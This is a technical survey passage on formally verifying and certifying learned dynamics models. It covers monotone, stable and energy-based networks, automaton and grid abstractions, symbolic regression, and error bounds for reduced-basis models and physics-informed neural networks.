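Monotone networks can be verified without checking a grid of inputs. In these networks, raising a given input either never lowers the output or never raises it. Using no negative weights, for example, guarantees the first. Suppose a network predicts stopping distance, and its design ensures that the prediction never falls with speed and never rises with deceleration. For speeds of 18 to 20 m/s and decelerations of 6 to 8 m/s², its longest predicted stop must be at 20 m/s and 6 m/s². Running the network once at that point gives the upper bound, and one run is enough however many inputs the network has. The design fails where the real effect changes direction, as with tyres,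 which grip better as the wheel begins to slip and then worse as it approaches locking.

A convex network's output curves only upwards, like a bowl, because the weights between its layers are non-negative and the slope of each neuron's response never decreases as its input rises. Finding the lowest output over a region is easy because an optimiser moving downhill can't get trapped in a higher local minimum. The highest output over a box is always at a corner, but checking every corner is feasible only with few variables: six give 64 corners, while 45 give far too many. Braking distance is a convex function of speed, but most dynamics curve both upwards and downwards.

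### Models that can't be unstable

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, build the conclusion of the proof into the model. They train two networks together. One, f̂, proposes how fast the state changes. The other is a Lyapunov function V, with its zero at the resting point. They make V convex, so that it has no other low point where the model could get stuck, and add a small multiple of the squared distance from the resting point. The finished model is

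f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂ + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

Here ∇V·f̂ is the rate at which V would change if the state followed f̂. If V already falls at a rate of at least αV, the ReLU is zero and the model uses f̂ unchanged. Otherwise the formula subtracts the smallest correction that makes V fall at rate αV. Either way, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so the state approaches the resting point from anywhere. Proving safety then takes little extra work. If V is at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every unsafe state, the model never reaches an unsafe state.

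The theorem holds for every setting of the weights, including the random ones before training. It therefore can't be evidence about the world. Suppose that the true system is dx/dt = x, so any deviation grows, and that f̂ has learned this perfectly. Take V = x² and α = 1. Then ∇V is 2x, the ReLU term is 2x² + x² = 3x², and

f = x − 2x · 3x²/4x² = −0.5x.

After three seconds, a real deviation of 1 has grown to 20, but the model predicts it has shrunk to 0.22. Other choices of V don't help, because every allowed V makes the model move towards zero. A verifier would correctly prove that the model is safe.

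Developers may not notice that a stable-by-construction model is wrong unless they have data from the unstable region, which the model would fit poorly. For example, some cars straighten out after a disturbance at low speed but spin above a critical speed. Such a model trained on slow driving could fit every recording and still predict that the car straightens out at any speed.

Restricting a model to be stable helps when the real system is stable. Manek and Kolter trained models of damped pendulums with up to eight links. An ordinary network's error kept growing over a long simulation, while the stable model's error eventually fell, since both the real pendulum and the model come to rest. The restriction is still slightly inaccurate here, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there, but the model has to predict that it falls.

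Later designs relax parts of this. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) covers discrete time steps, random dynamics and non-convex Lyapunov functions. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) lets the system settle into a set of states instead of a single point. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) trains a controller alongside the model and guarantees that the model is stable under it. However, the projection guarantees this by changing the model until the controller works, so if the controller is bad, the projection alters the predicted physics instead of correcting the controller.

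A valid bound on the model's error would reveal all of these mistakes. In the example, the model predicts −0.5x and the true value is x, so the error at x = 1 is 1.5. A verifier that had to allow for an error that large could no longer prove that the deviation shrinks.

### Models that keep track of energy

Hamiltonian networks learn an energy function H and derive the motion from it in a way that keeps H constant. They suit planets and frictionless pendulums. Port-Hamiltonian networks add friction and outside forces:

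dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu,

where u is the control input and G describes how it acts. The matrix J moves energy around without changing the total, and R, which can only remove energy, represents friction. The design guarantees these properties of J and R whatever the network learns. It follows that

dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H + ∇Hᵀ G u.

The first term is never positive, so energy can't rise by more than the work the motors put in. Suppose a 5-kilogram robot starts with 50 joules and its motors supply at most 100 watts. After two seconds it has at most 250 joules. If H includes kinetic energy and the rest of the energy is never negative, the robot moves at no more than √(2 × 250/5) = 10 m/s. The verifier can establish this bound without computing a reachable set, regardless of the number of variables.

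A limit on energy restricts how hard a robot can hit something but barely constrains where it will be. The proof also assumes that the learned H is the real energy and that the list of energy sources is complete. A robot with an unmodelled spring under tension could exceed the limit. Simulating the model in finite steps can also add energy, unless the developers choose a method that prevents it. Ghosh's open problems include learning models that preserve physical structure by construction and verifying learned dynamics under new interventions.

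### Accuracy on real systems, and who can read the result

For machines with a few smoothly changing variables, the restrictions seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Affine pieces were nearly as accurate as a smooth network on the two-variable test, and the race-car model with 16 constants predicted new data better than an unrestricted network. The evidence beyond such machines is limited. The largest system compared above has 28 variables and exists only in a simulator, the real vehicle was a toy-sized car, and no test included a crowd, a power grid or a camera. There are good reasons to expect a larger loss of accuracy where bodies collide or small differences grow chaotically.

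A model that is easy to verify isn't necessarily easy to read. A SINDy equation with five terms is both. A Koopman model with hand-picked coordinates is readable in principle, but few people would audit a matrix with 131 rows, and Nath and colleagues' encoder is an ordinary opaque network. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* calls its latent space interpretable, but its soundness guarantee doesn't require the coordinates to have a known meaning. A piecewise affine model with 10,000 pieces is hard to read, even though each piece is easy to read on its own.

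Nobody can interpret the weights of monotone, stable or energy-based networks, but people can understand and dispute the restrictions placed on them. For example, if a network is restricted so that predicted grip always rises with wheel slip, a tyre engineer can reject the model without seeing the network, because more slip does not always mean more grip.

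## Can a readable model be extracted from a trained network?

Restricting a network in advance limits what it can learn. Developers can instead train whatever network predicts best and then build a smaller model from it, such as a table of states, an equation or a short program. People can check the smaller model, and a verifier can use it as its target.

A readable model extracted from a trained network can be a faithful summary, which usually agrees with the network, or a sound abstraction, which provably covers everything the network can do. Suppose a network predicts a car's braking deceleration, and its output is between 7.3 and 7.7 m/s² in 99% of tests. "The car decelerates at 7.5 m/s²" is then a faithful summary. If a verifier has shown that the output stays between 5 and 8 m/s² for every permitted input, that range is a sound abstraction. The summary is more precise for a typical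 stop, but a safety proof needs the range because a crash may happen in the other 1% of cases.

Neither covers the network's own mistakes. If the true deceleration can differ from the network's prediction by 0.3 m/s², the range has to widen to 4.7–8.3 m/s². Engineers can also compare the readable model directly with the car. Then it doesn't matter whether the model agrees with the network, which only helped them find it.

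### Automata from questions and answers

A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. In a world model, the symbols could be actions, and some of the states could be crashes. Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the automaton should accept a particular string of symbols. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton is right about every string. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample.

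Suppose L* is learning an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The empty string qualifies, so L* starts with one accepting state. "0" also qualifies, so it can lead back to that state, but "1" doesn't, so it needs a second state. Testing "10" and "11" shows where each symbol leads from the second state. After these five membership queries, L* proposes the correct two-state automaton. But the same five answers would also fit a rule that changes after the thirtieth symbol. Only the equivalence query can rule that out, so L*'s guarantee of correctness depends on that query.

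*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to networks that read a string one symbol at a time and store what they have read as a list of numbers. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Exact equivalence queries are probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them by comparing the L* automaton with a second, rougher one. Their software builds this second automaton by grouping the network's internal states into regions, starting with a single region. When the two automata classify a string differently, the software runs the network on it to find out which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample; otherwise, the software splits a region.

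Every counterexample found this way is genuine. However, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network. In 36 of 54 tests with small random languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one other test, it stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

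A harder test used networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, and the automata extracted from them gave the same answer on 99.98% of those strings. But the automata handled nesting only up to 8 levels deep, while the training strings went up to 11. No finite automaton can handle every depth, since it would need more states for each new level. The automata summarise the networks very well, but a proof that relied on them could fail at the ninth level of nesting.

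Extraction was better at exposing faults in the networks. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. The method never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last automaton it generated had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings.

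### Grids that leave nothing out

To get a sound abstraction, a verifier can divide the possible states into cells and work out which cells can follow which. Suppose a system has a single variable x between −1 and 1. A network predicts that the next value will be 0.5x, and the true value is never more than 0.1 away from this prediction. Four equal cells give this table:

| Current cell | Range of true next values | Possible next cells |
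|---|---|---|
| A: −1 to −0.5 | −0.6 to −0.15 | A, B |
| B: −0.5 to 0 | −0.35 to 0.1 | B, C |
| C: 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.35 | B, C |
| D: 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.6 | C, D |

Cells B and C lead only to B and C. A state that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 therefore stays there forever, and a reader can check this from two rows of the table. The proof covers the real system as well as the network, because the second column includes the error of 0.1. The proof would still hold with any error up to 0.25. For a larger network, the verifier can compute the second column with the linear bounds described earlier.

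The first row of the table also allows a state to stay in A forever. This can't happen, because a state at −1 is at −0.6 or higher after one step and at −0.4 or higher after two. A verifier using these four cells therefore can't prove that every state reaches the middle. With eight cells it can, because the cell from −1 to −0.75 leads only to cells between −0.75 and −0.25, and the cell from −0.75 to −0.5 leads only to cells between −0.5 and 0.

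With random noise, the table becomes a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In a grid, this probability depends on where the state is within its cell, so an *interval* Markov decision process gives the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose the next value is 0.5x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A state at 0.5 then has a 0.6% chance of landing above 0.5, while a state at 0 has almost no chance. The abstraction records only that the chance of leaving the middle is between 0 and 0.6%. Assuming the worst case at every step, a verifier can guarantee only a 94% chance of staying in the middle for ten steps. The true chance is above 99%, because a state near the edge soon moves towards the centre.

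Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build such abstractions from neural networks with added noise. They then choose the controller that makes success most likely, assuming the least favorable probabilities within the intervals. By their theorem, the chance that the noisy network meets the specification lies between the two limits calculated on the grid. The theorem doesn't cover any difference between the network and the system that supplied its training data.

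To save cells, Adams and colleagues start with a coarse grid and split only the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. In a test where a car had to overtake an obstacle, most of the splits were around the obstacle's corners. The final grid had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid of the same fineness. The last column below gives the number of divisions per variable in a uniform grid with the same number of cells.

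| State variables | Cells | Time on a laptop | Equivalent divisions per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 65 seconds | 39 |
| 3 (car) | 10,000 | 36 minutes | 22 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2 hours | 7 |

As variables are added, the grid gets coarser and the computation still takes longer. Even with four parts per variable, as in the table for x, a drone with 12 variables would need 17 million cells. The abstraction also needs probabilities for pairs of cells, and 15,000 cells form 225 million pairs for each action. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) is part of ongoing work on tighter abstractions, but even if a method needs fewer cells per variable, the total still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

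A large grid, like a model with thousands of flat pieces, is hard to read as a whole. People can check the ranges, the noise and the specification, and a program can check the table.

### A small network as the abstraction

The cells don't have to form a regular grid. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, let a small ReLU network choose them. Their starting point is a known equation, dx/dt = f(x), which is too complicated for the verifier. They train a network N to imitate f, using counterexamples from an automated logic solver, until the solver proves that the two never differ by more than a chosen limit ε. The abstraction is then

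dx/dt = N(x) + d, where |d| ≤ ε.

The abstraction is sound because, along any true path, f(x) differs from N(x) by at most ε, so some permitted d makes up the difference and the path is also a path of the abstraction. The verifier then analyzes the network as a hybrid automaton, as in the later comparison by Edwards and colleagues.

In six tests, the abstractions had only 6 to 32 regions, and the method proved safety every time. Flow*, which works on the equations directly, proved safety in two of the tests and was much faster in both. On a model of a jet engine, Flow* took 1.3 seconds and the method took 215. The method succeeded on two systems whose equations become infinitely steep at some point, where Flow* can't be used because it relies on derivatives.

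Abate and colleagues use the network to simplify an equation that people already have. Without an equation, the solver has nothing to compare the network with. A large trained network could replace that equation, but the solver already accounts for most of the running time on small systems, and Abate and colleagues describe handling more variables as an open challenge.

### Learned states with a measured error

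A grid may contain many cells that the controller never visits. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, instead train a network to group the states. An encoder turns each state into a short string of bits, so nine bits give 512 latent states. Training also produces a controller that chooses actions from the bits alone, and the probabilities of moving between latent states. A few bits record facts in the specification, such as "this state is unsafe", which the software copies from the real state. A standard algorithm can then calculate the probability of failure in the finite model.

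The learned model isn't a sound abstraction, but it comes with a measured error. Let L_R be the average difference between the rewards in the real system and in the model. Let L_P be the average distance between their probabilities for the next latent state. On average, the behaviour that follows from a real state differs from the model's by at most

(L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ).

The discount factor γ is below 1 and gives less weight to later events. The division by 1 − γ accounts for errors that accumulate over a run.

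Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, with 512 to 16,384 latent states. The new controllers generally performed about as well as the originals. For the pole balanced on a cart, the model gave a 3.2% discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, L_R was at most 0.005 and L_P at most 0.40, so the bound on the difference between this probability and the true one is (0.005 + 0.99 × 0.40)/(1 − 0.99), or about 40. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. Across the five tasks, the bound ranges from 15 to 68. Guaranteeing the failure probability to within one percentage point would require an L_P of about 0.0001, and the lowest reported value was 0.13.

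Even a tight bound of this kind would only weakly support a safety proof, because it averages over the states the controller usually visits. Discounting also gives late failures less weight; with γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Only the reserved bits have an agreed meaning, so people can't check the model by reading it.

Later work links learning the model more closely with learning the controller. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) alternates between improving the model and improving the controller, so the controller doesn't have to be trained first and converted afterwards. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends theorems on safe policy improvement to deep learning. These theorems guarantee that an updated controller is no worse than the old one.

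*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a research agenda that builds on these results. An agent would derive its rewards from a logical specification, verify its world model while learning it, and keep updating its estimate of the model's error. A language model would also write world models as programs for a probabilistic model checker, a tool that calculates the probability that a system meets its specification. The language model would revise the program if the checker found a problem.

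In the agenda's main example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor is evaluating a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the route as uncertified until there is more data. This would be a clear improvement on reporting a single average error. Delgrange accepts that current error estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. The programs have the same weakness as other code world models, since a model checker can't detect that a program omits the forklifts.

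### Equations that replace the network

A short equation is easier to audit than thousands of cells. Symbolic regression searches for one by trying combinations of variables, constants and operations, and favours formulas that are accurate and simple. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the formula's length, so searching directly on raw data can take too long. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) therefore trained a network first, then searched for formulas that reproduce individual parts of it.

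*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 30 years of positions and velocities for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. One part of the network takes a pair of bodies and outputs a three-dimensional vector. The network adds up these vectors for each body and divides the sum by a trainable number to get the body's acceleration. This design makes the vectors act as forces and the trainable numbers act as masses. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the learned force, and the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation.

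The transformer that predicted orbits without learning gravitation had no part required to represent a force. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into their network and trained it on randomly rotated data, so that direction in space wouldn't matter. Their success shows that people can extract a law from a network designed with a part that represents it. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) imposed fewer restrictions on the network for a similar problem. That network captured the right dynamics, but its internal variables mixed distance and velocity, and someone has to separate them to get the equations into their familiar form.

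The extracted law predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network did, especially after the researchers used it to re-estimate the masses, so it was a poor summary of the network. A safety proof could use the formula without relying on the network, with an error allowance measured against the planets' observed motion. The allowance would still be necessary because Newton's law slightly mispredicts Mercury's orbit.

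This kind of extraction is the most attractive for a safety proof, but here too the researchers already knew the law they were looking for. They claim only that the search produces a list of simple candidate equations, not that it always finds the right one. For an unfamiliar system, engineers would have to choose among candidates that fit the data almost equally well but may make different predictions outside it.

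### Programs, and proofs that use the mechanism

The readable model can be a program when the task has discrete steps. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called MIPS that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data, simplifies that network's weights and groups its internal states into clusters. It then tries to interpret the clusters as bits or whole numbers.

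In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, the internal states form four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. In another case, the internal values might be 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can replace the values with 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the network's transitions between these values.

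MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. That comparison is out of date, since today's language models are far better at writing code, but MIPS is still interesting because it derives the algorithm from the network's internal states, without using programs written by people. Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved if the program passes every test case, which doesn't prove that it matches the network on all inputs. They also left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. A network trained on noisy measurements of tyres and roads would probably not have such tidy clusters.

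People can also use what they learn about a network's mechanism without replacing the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The most direct way to prove their accuracy is to run them on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, that is already about 17 million lists. If researchers know how the network compares numbers, they can treat many lists together. The study found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs.

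It also gives a stricter way to grade explanations than asking whether they sound plausible. If an explanation leaves out something important, a proof based on it can guarantee only a low accuracy, even if the network's true accuracy is high.

The main obstacle is what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors", small leftover effects with no pattern that a proof could use. If 100 such effects each change the output by up to 0.01 in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. The paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases. These might work for larger networks, but they would not be proofs. The paper's own proofs cover only average accuracy, in networks with a single layer and no ordinary feed-forward neurons.

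### What an agent's choices reveal

An AI system that plans well presumably has some model of its surroundings, and that model might be worth extracting. If the developer won't share the weights, outsiders can only watch what the system does. Richens and others proved in 2025 that observers can work out the environment's approximate transition probabilities from an agent's choices in the ideal case where the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a very large class.

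*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine the world model in the areas where an agent does badly. For any set of goals on which the agent falls well short of the best possible result, the same behaviour would be nearly optimal in some false world model. For example, a robot might take the same long route if it planned badly in a building with an open shortcut or planned well in one where the shortcut was blocked.

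The theorem also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose the agent always falls more than 50% short of the best possible success rate but appears no more than 10% short under the false model. If the goals have up to ten stages and a perfect agent could reach one of them with certainty, at least one transition probability in the false model is off by more than 0.4/(1.9 × 10), or about 2 percentage points.

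Where the agent does well, Lu and colleagues can recover individual probabilities by offering it carefully chosen goals. Suppose a sticky door opens 72% of the time, and the agent gets nine attempts. For each r from 0 to 8, the agent chooses between the goals "the door opens exactly r times" and "the door opens exactly r + 1 times". An ideal agent prefers 7 to both 6 and 8, so the method estimates the probability as (7 + 0.5)/10, or 75%. For an ideal agent, the error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), where n is the number of attempts, so the estimate is within 5 percentage points after nine attempts and within half a point after 99. The margin is wider for imperfect agents.

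In a simulated maze, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often went round in circles when its goal was to write on the paper.

However, the method needs the transitions' true probabilities, or good estimates from a simulator or recorded data, to decide which transitions pass. Auditors can therefore use it to check whether an agent has learned how a door behaves if they have already measured that door, but not to obtain a world model of a building that only the agent has explored.

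## How is a fast approximation of a trusted model certified?

Engineers sometimes have a world model they trust but can't use because it is too slow. A detailed simulation of the air in a data centre, for example, can take hours for one scenario, while a controller that adjusts the cooling needs an answer within seconds. The engineers can replace the simulation with a faster surrogate and check it against the trusted equations, which isn't possible for most learned models. They can substitute the surrogate's answer into the equations, measure how far it is from satisfying them, and calculate the largest error that could explain the mismatch.

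### Building a small model from a large one

An established way to do this is the reduced-basis method, which *Reduced Basis Methods* (Ohlberger and Rave, 2015) describes in detail. It suits equations whose parameters change from one use to the next, such as the heat from the servers and the settings of the cooling units. Engineers run the full simulation for a few parameter values and store the results as *snapshots*. For any other value, they assume the answer is a weighted sum of the snapshots. With 20 snapshots, the computer finds 20 weights instead of perhaps a million temperatures.

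Twenty weights generally can't satisfy a million equations, and the mismatch is called the *residual*. The method chooses the weights by projection, requiring the residual to have no component in the direction of any snapshot. This gives 20 equations for the 20 weights.

Preparation is slow, but it happens only once. If the parameters only multiply Q fixed parts of the equations, the computer can project each part onto the N snapshots in advance. For a new parameter value, it needs on the order of QN² operations to assemble the small equations, N³ to solve them and Q²N² to find the size of the residual. With N = 20 and Q = 3, that is roughly 13,000 operations, regardless of the size of the full simulation.

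Engineers also use the error bound to choose the snapshots. They list many parameter values, compute the bound for each with the current small model, and run the full simulation only where the bound is largest. They add the result to the snapshots and repeat until the bound for every listed value is below their tolerance. This *greedy* search is practical because it doesn't run the full simulation at every value. The list can't include every possible value, but the computer can calculate the bound for any new value when the small model is used.

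For the linear problems that suit the method best, Ohlberger and Rave prove that the best possible basis of N vectors has an error of at most Ce^(−cN^(1/Q)), where C and c are positive constants. If Q = 1, each additional vector reduces this bound by the same factor, so a small basis can be very accurate. The bound falls more slowly for larger Q.

### Deriving the error bound

Suppose that a data centre has two server rooms. The first loses 2 kW of heat for each degree it is above the outside temperature, and the second loses 4 kW. The servers produce 2 kW in the first room and 4 kW in the second. In matrix form, the temperatures u satisfy

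Au = f, with A = diag(2, 4) and f = (2, 4),

so both rooms settle at 1 degree above the outside and u = (1, 1).

Now suppose the only basis vector is (1, 0), which describes warmth in the first room alone. Projection gives the equation 2w = 2 for its weight w, so w = 1 and the approximation is (1, 0). The residual is f − A(1, 0) = (0, 4), so the approximation fails to account for 4 kW of heat in the second room.

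To turn this into a limit on the temperature error, engineers need the stability constant α, the largest number for which e·Ae ≥ α‖e‖² for every possible error e. Here α is 2, because an error of one degree always leaves at least 2 kW unexplained. Write e for the difference between the true solution and the approximation. Then Ae equals the residual r, and

α‖e‖² ≤ e·Ae = e·r ≤ ‖e‖‖r‖, which gives ‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖/α.

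The bound is therefore 4/2 = 2 degrees, and the true error is 1 degree. The bound is too high because the formula uses only the size of the residual, so it has to allow for an error in the first room, which loses heat more slowly.

The bound is at most ‖A‖/α times the true error, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. This is because r = Ae, so the size of the residual is at most ‖A‖‖e‖. In this example, the limit is 4/2 = 2, and the bound reaches this limit.

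Unlike the statistical bounds discussed earlier, this bound does not require guessing how smooth an unknown function is or assuming that future data will resemble the calibration data. The equations determine α, and the bound holds for each answer separately, including answers far from every snapshot.

### When the bound is wrong or useless

For a large simulation, computing α exactly would take too long, so engineers use a lower limit. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) describes a common way to get one, the successive constraint method. However, *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) warns that the method's guarantee covers only the finite version of the equations the computer solves, so the computed limit can exceed the true α. In the two-room example, an α of 5 would give an error bound of 0.8 degrees, less than the true error.

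Even with a correct α, the bound may be many times larger than the error, which makes it useless. This can happen when moving air carries heat much faster than conduction spreads it, because α is then small compared with ‖A‖. Ballarin and Iliescu (2024), in *A Priori Error Bounds for POD-ROMs for Fluids*, describe the theory of reduced models for fluids as still under development.

Long runs cause a similar problem. For processes like heat conduction, Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues (2022), in *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs*, use the bound

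(1/α)·√(Δt·(‖R₁‖² + ‖R₂‖² + …)),

where Δt is the length of a time step and R₁, R₂ and so on are the residuals at each step. If the residuals stay the same size, a run four times as long has a bound on its accumulated error that is twice as large. This is mild because conduction smooths errors out. In systems that amplify differences, the bound grows much faster, as it did for the stretching factor L above 1.

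Some systems have no small linear basis at all. Ohlberger and Rave give the example of a sharp front moving along a line, such as hot air entering a cold duct. No weighted sum of snapshots has a sharp front at a point where none of the snapshots has one. They prove that any basis of N vectors has an error of at least

½·N^(−1/2)

for some position of the front. If the hot air is at 1 and the cold air at 0, an error of 0.01 takes at least 2,500 vectors, and an error of 0.001 takes at least 250,000. Yet a single number, the position of the front, describes the whole state. A neural network can use such a number because its output doesn't have to be a weighted sum of fixed patterns.

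The bound covers only the distance between the reduced model and the trusted one. Suppose the reduced model is within 0.2 °C of the simulation, the simulation is within 0.1 °C of the exact solution of its equations, and the equations are within 0.5 °C of the real room. A safety proof then has to allow for an error of 0.8 °C. Ohlberger and Rave mention newer methods that bound the reduced model's distance to the exact solution directly. The 0.5 °C still has to come from measurements of the room, and it could be far too small if an air vent is blocked and the equations don't account for it.

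### Neural networks that solve known equations

The derivation applies however the approximation was found, so it also works for a neural network's output. A physics-informed neural network takes a place and a time and outputs the equation's solution there, such as the temperature. Training substitutes the network's output into the equation at many sample points and adjusts the weights to shrink the residual. For an equation that describes how pollutants spread in groundwater, a conventional solver takes 60 seconds and the trained network takes 0.003 seconds.

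The bound requires a limit on the residual everywhere, including between the sample points. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) computes this limit with a method called ∂-CROWN. Because the equations contain rates of change, the method extends the linear relaxation that verifiers use for a network's output to the output's derivatives. It then splits the range of places and times wherever its limit is furthest above the sampled values. The table gives the largest squared residual for four published networks.

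| Equation | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples | Certified limit | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separating alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

In the last row, a test with 10,000 samples missed a residual almost 20,000 times larger than the largest it found. The certified limit is less than 2% above the worst value from a million samples, so the proof here is sound and tight. But the proof took four weeks for a network with seven layers of 40 neurons, and Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for larger networks and more complicated equations.

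They also point out that their method gives no formal guarantee about the error in the solution itself. Such a guarantee requires a stability constant as well as a certified residual, as *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) explains.

### From a small residual to a small error

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) supplies both. A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the heat supplied at every point of a rod, and outputs the whole solution. It can handle many inputs, while a physics-informed network usually solves a single case. Certifying each residual took under ten minutes on a graphics processor. The errors in the table are the largest at any point, except for Burgers' equation, where they are root-mean-square errors.

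| Equation | Certified residual | Certified limit on the error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.94 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| Burgers | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.002 |
| Helmholtz (vibrations) | 0.28 | 18 | 0.0007 |

The Poisson equation describes steady heat flow, among other things. In one dimension, on an interval of length 1, the error is at most the residual divided by 8, plus any error at the ends. The residual contributes 0.014 to this bound and the ends contribute 0.002. The bound is about five times the measured error, which may well be good enough for a safety proof.

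For the Helmholtz equation, the upper bound on the error is about 26,000 times the measured error. Hsiang and colleagues know the largest residual to within 0.001, so the gap comes from the stability constant. They tested the equation near resonance, where a slight push can cause a huge vibration. A small residual could therefore accompany a huge error, and the bound has to cover that case even though this network didn't make such an error. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) also develops guaranteed lower bounds on the error, which could help engineers tell whether a large upper bound reflects a bad network or an overly conservative formula.

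The residual can still warn of a problem when it gives no practical limit on the error. Hsiang and colleagues ran a network for 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves. The equation amplifies small differences, so any limit on the error would have to grow exponentially with time. The network's largest residual stayed below 10 for eight steps and then rose to about 100,000 by the eleventh, although the predicted waves still looked moderate in size.

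They also bounded the output of a weather network with 572.5 million parameters, about four times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. For one recorded state of the atmosphere, they proved that the network's six-hour forecast is at most 47.24 °C anywhere in California, just above the 47.19 °C they found by sampling. The proof took 3.6 hours, over half the length of the forecast. The bound applies only to the network's output, so the real temperature could have been higher.

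### When the network's output is itself a certificate

Some control problems need much less accuracy. A Lyapunov function, for instance, only has to fall as the system moves. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, considers networks trained to produce such functions by solving an equation. For example, if a deviation x shrinks at the rate dx/dt = −x, the equation might require a function V that falls at the rate x². The exact solution is V = x²/2. A network that outputs 0.6x² is 20% too high, but its output still falls, at the rate 1.2x², so it is a valid Lyapunov function.

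Liu proves that bounding the residual in one direction is enough for this purpose. Bounding it in both directions also bounds the relative error. The same approach applies to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution gives the lowest achievable cost from each state. It also shows how far a controller based on the network is from the best possible one.

Error bounds also exist for other kinds of equation. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) treats equations that depend only on time, including some whose solutions become infinite, and uses interval arithmetic to enclose the true solution between two limits. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (2026) covers problems with a moving boundary, such as melting and contact between bodies.

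### Checking each answer before using it

Certifying a network in advance for every input is difficult, but a controller only needs a guarantee for the answer it is about to use. Haasdonk and colleagues check each answer separately. Their neural network predicts the weights on the vectors of a reduced basis. Its output is therefore a weighted sum of those vectors, so the existing error bound applies without any analysis of the network.

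If the error bound is within the tolerance, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise it solves the reduced equations, which takes longer because it has to compute the time steps one after another. If that answer also fails the check, the system runs the full simulation, adds the result to the basis and retrains the network. The final output is therefore always within the tolerance of the full simulation, and a bad network only makes the system slower. *Application of an adaptive model hierarchy to parametrized optimal control problems* (2024) extends the method to control and finds that computing the error bound is now the main bottleneck.

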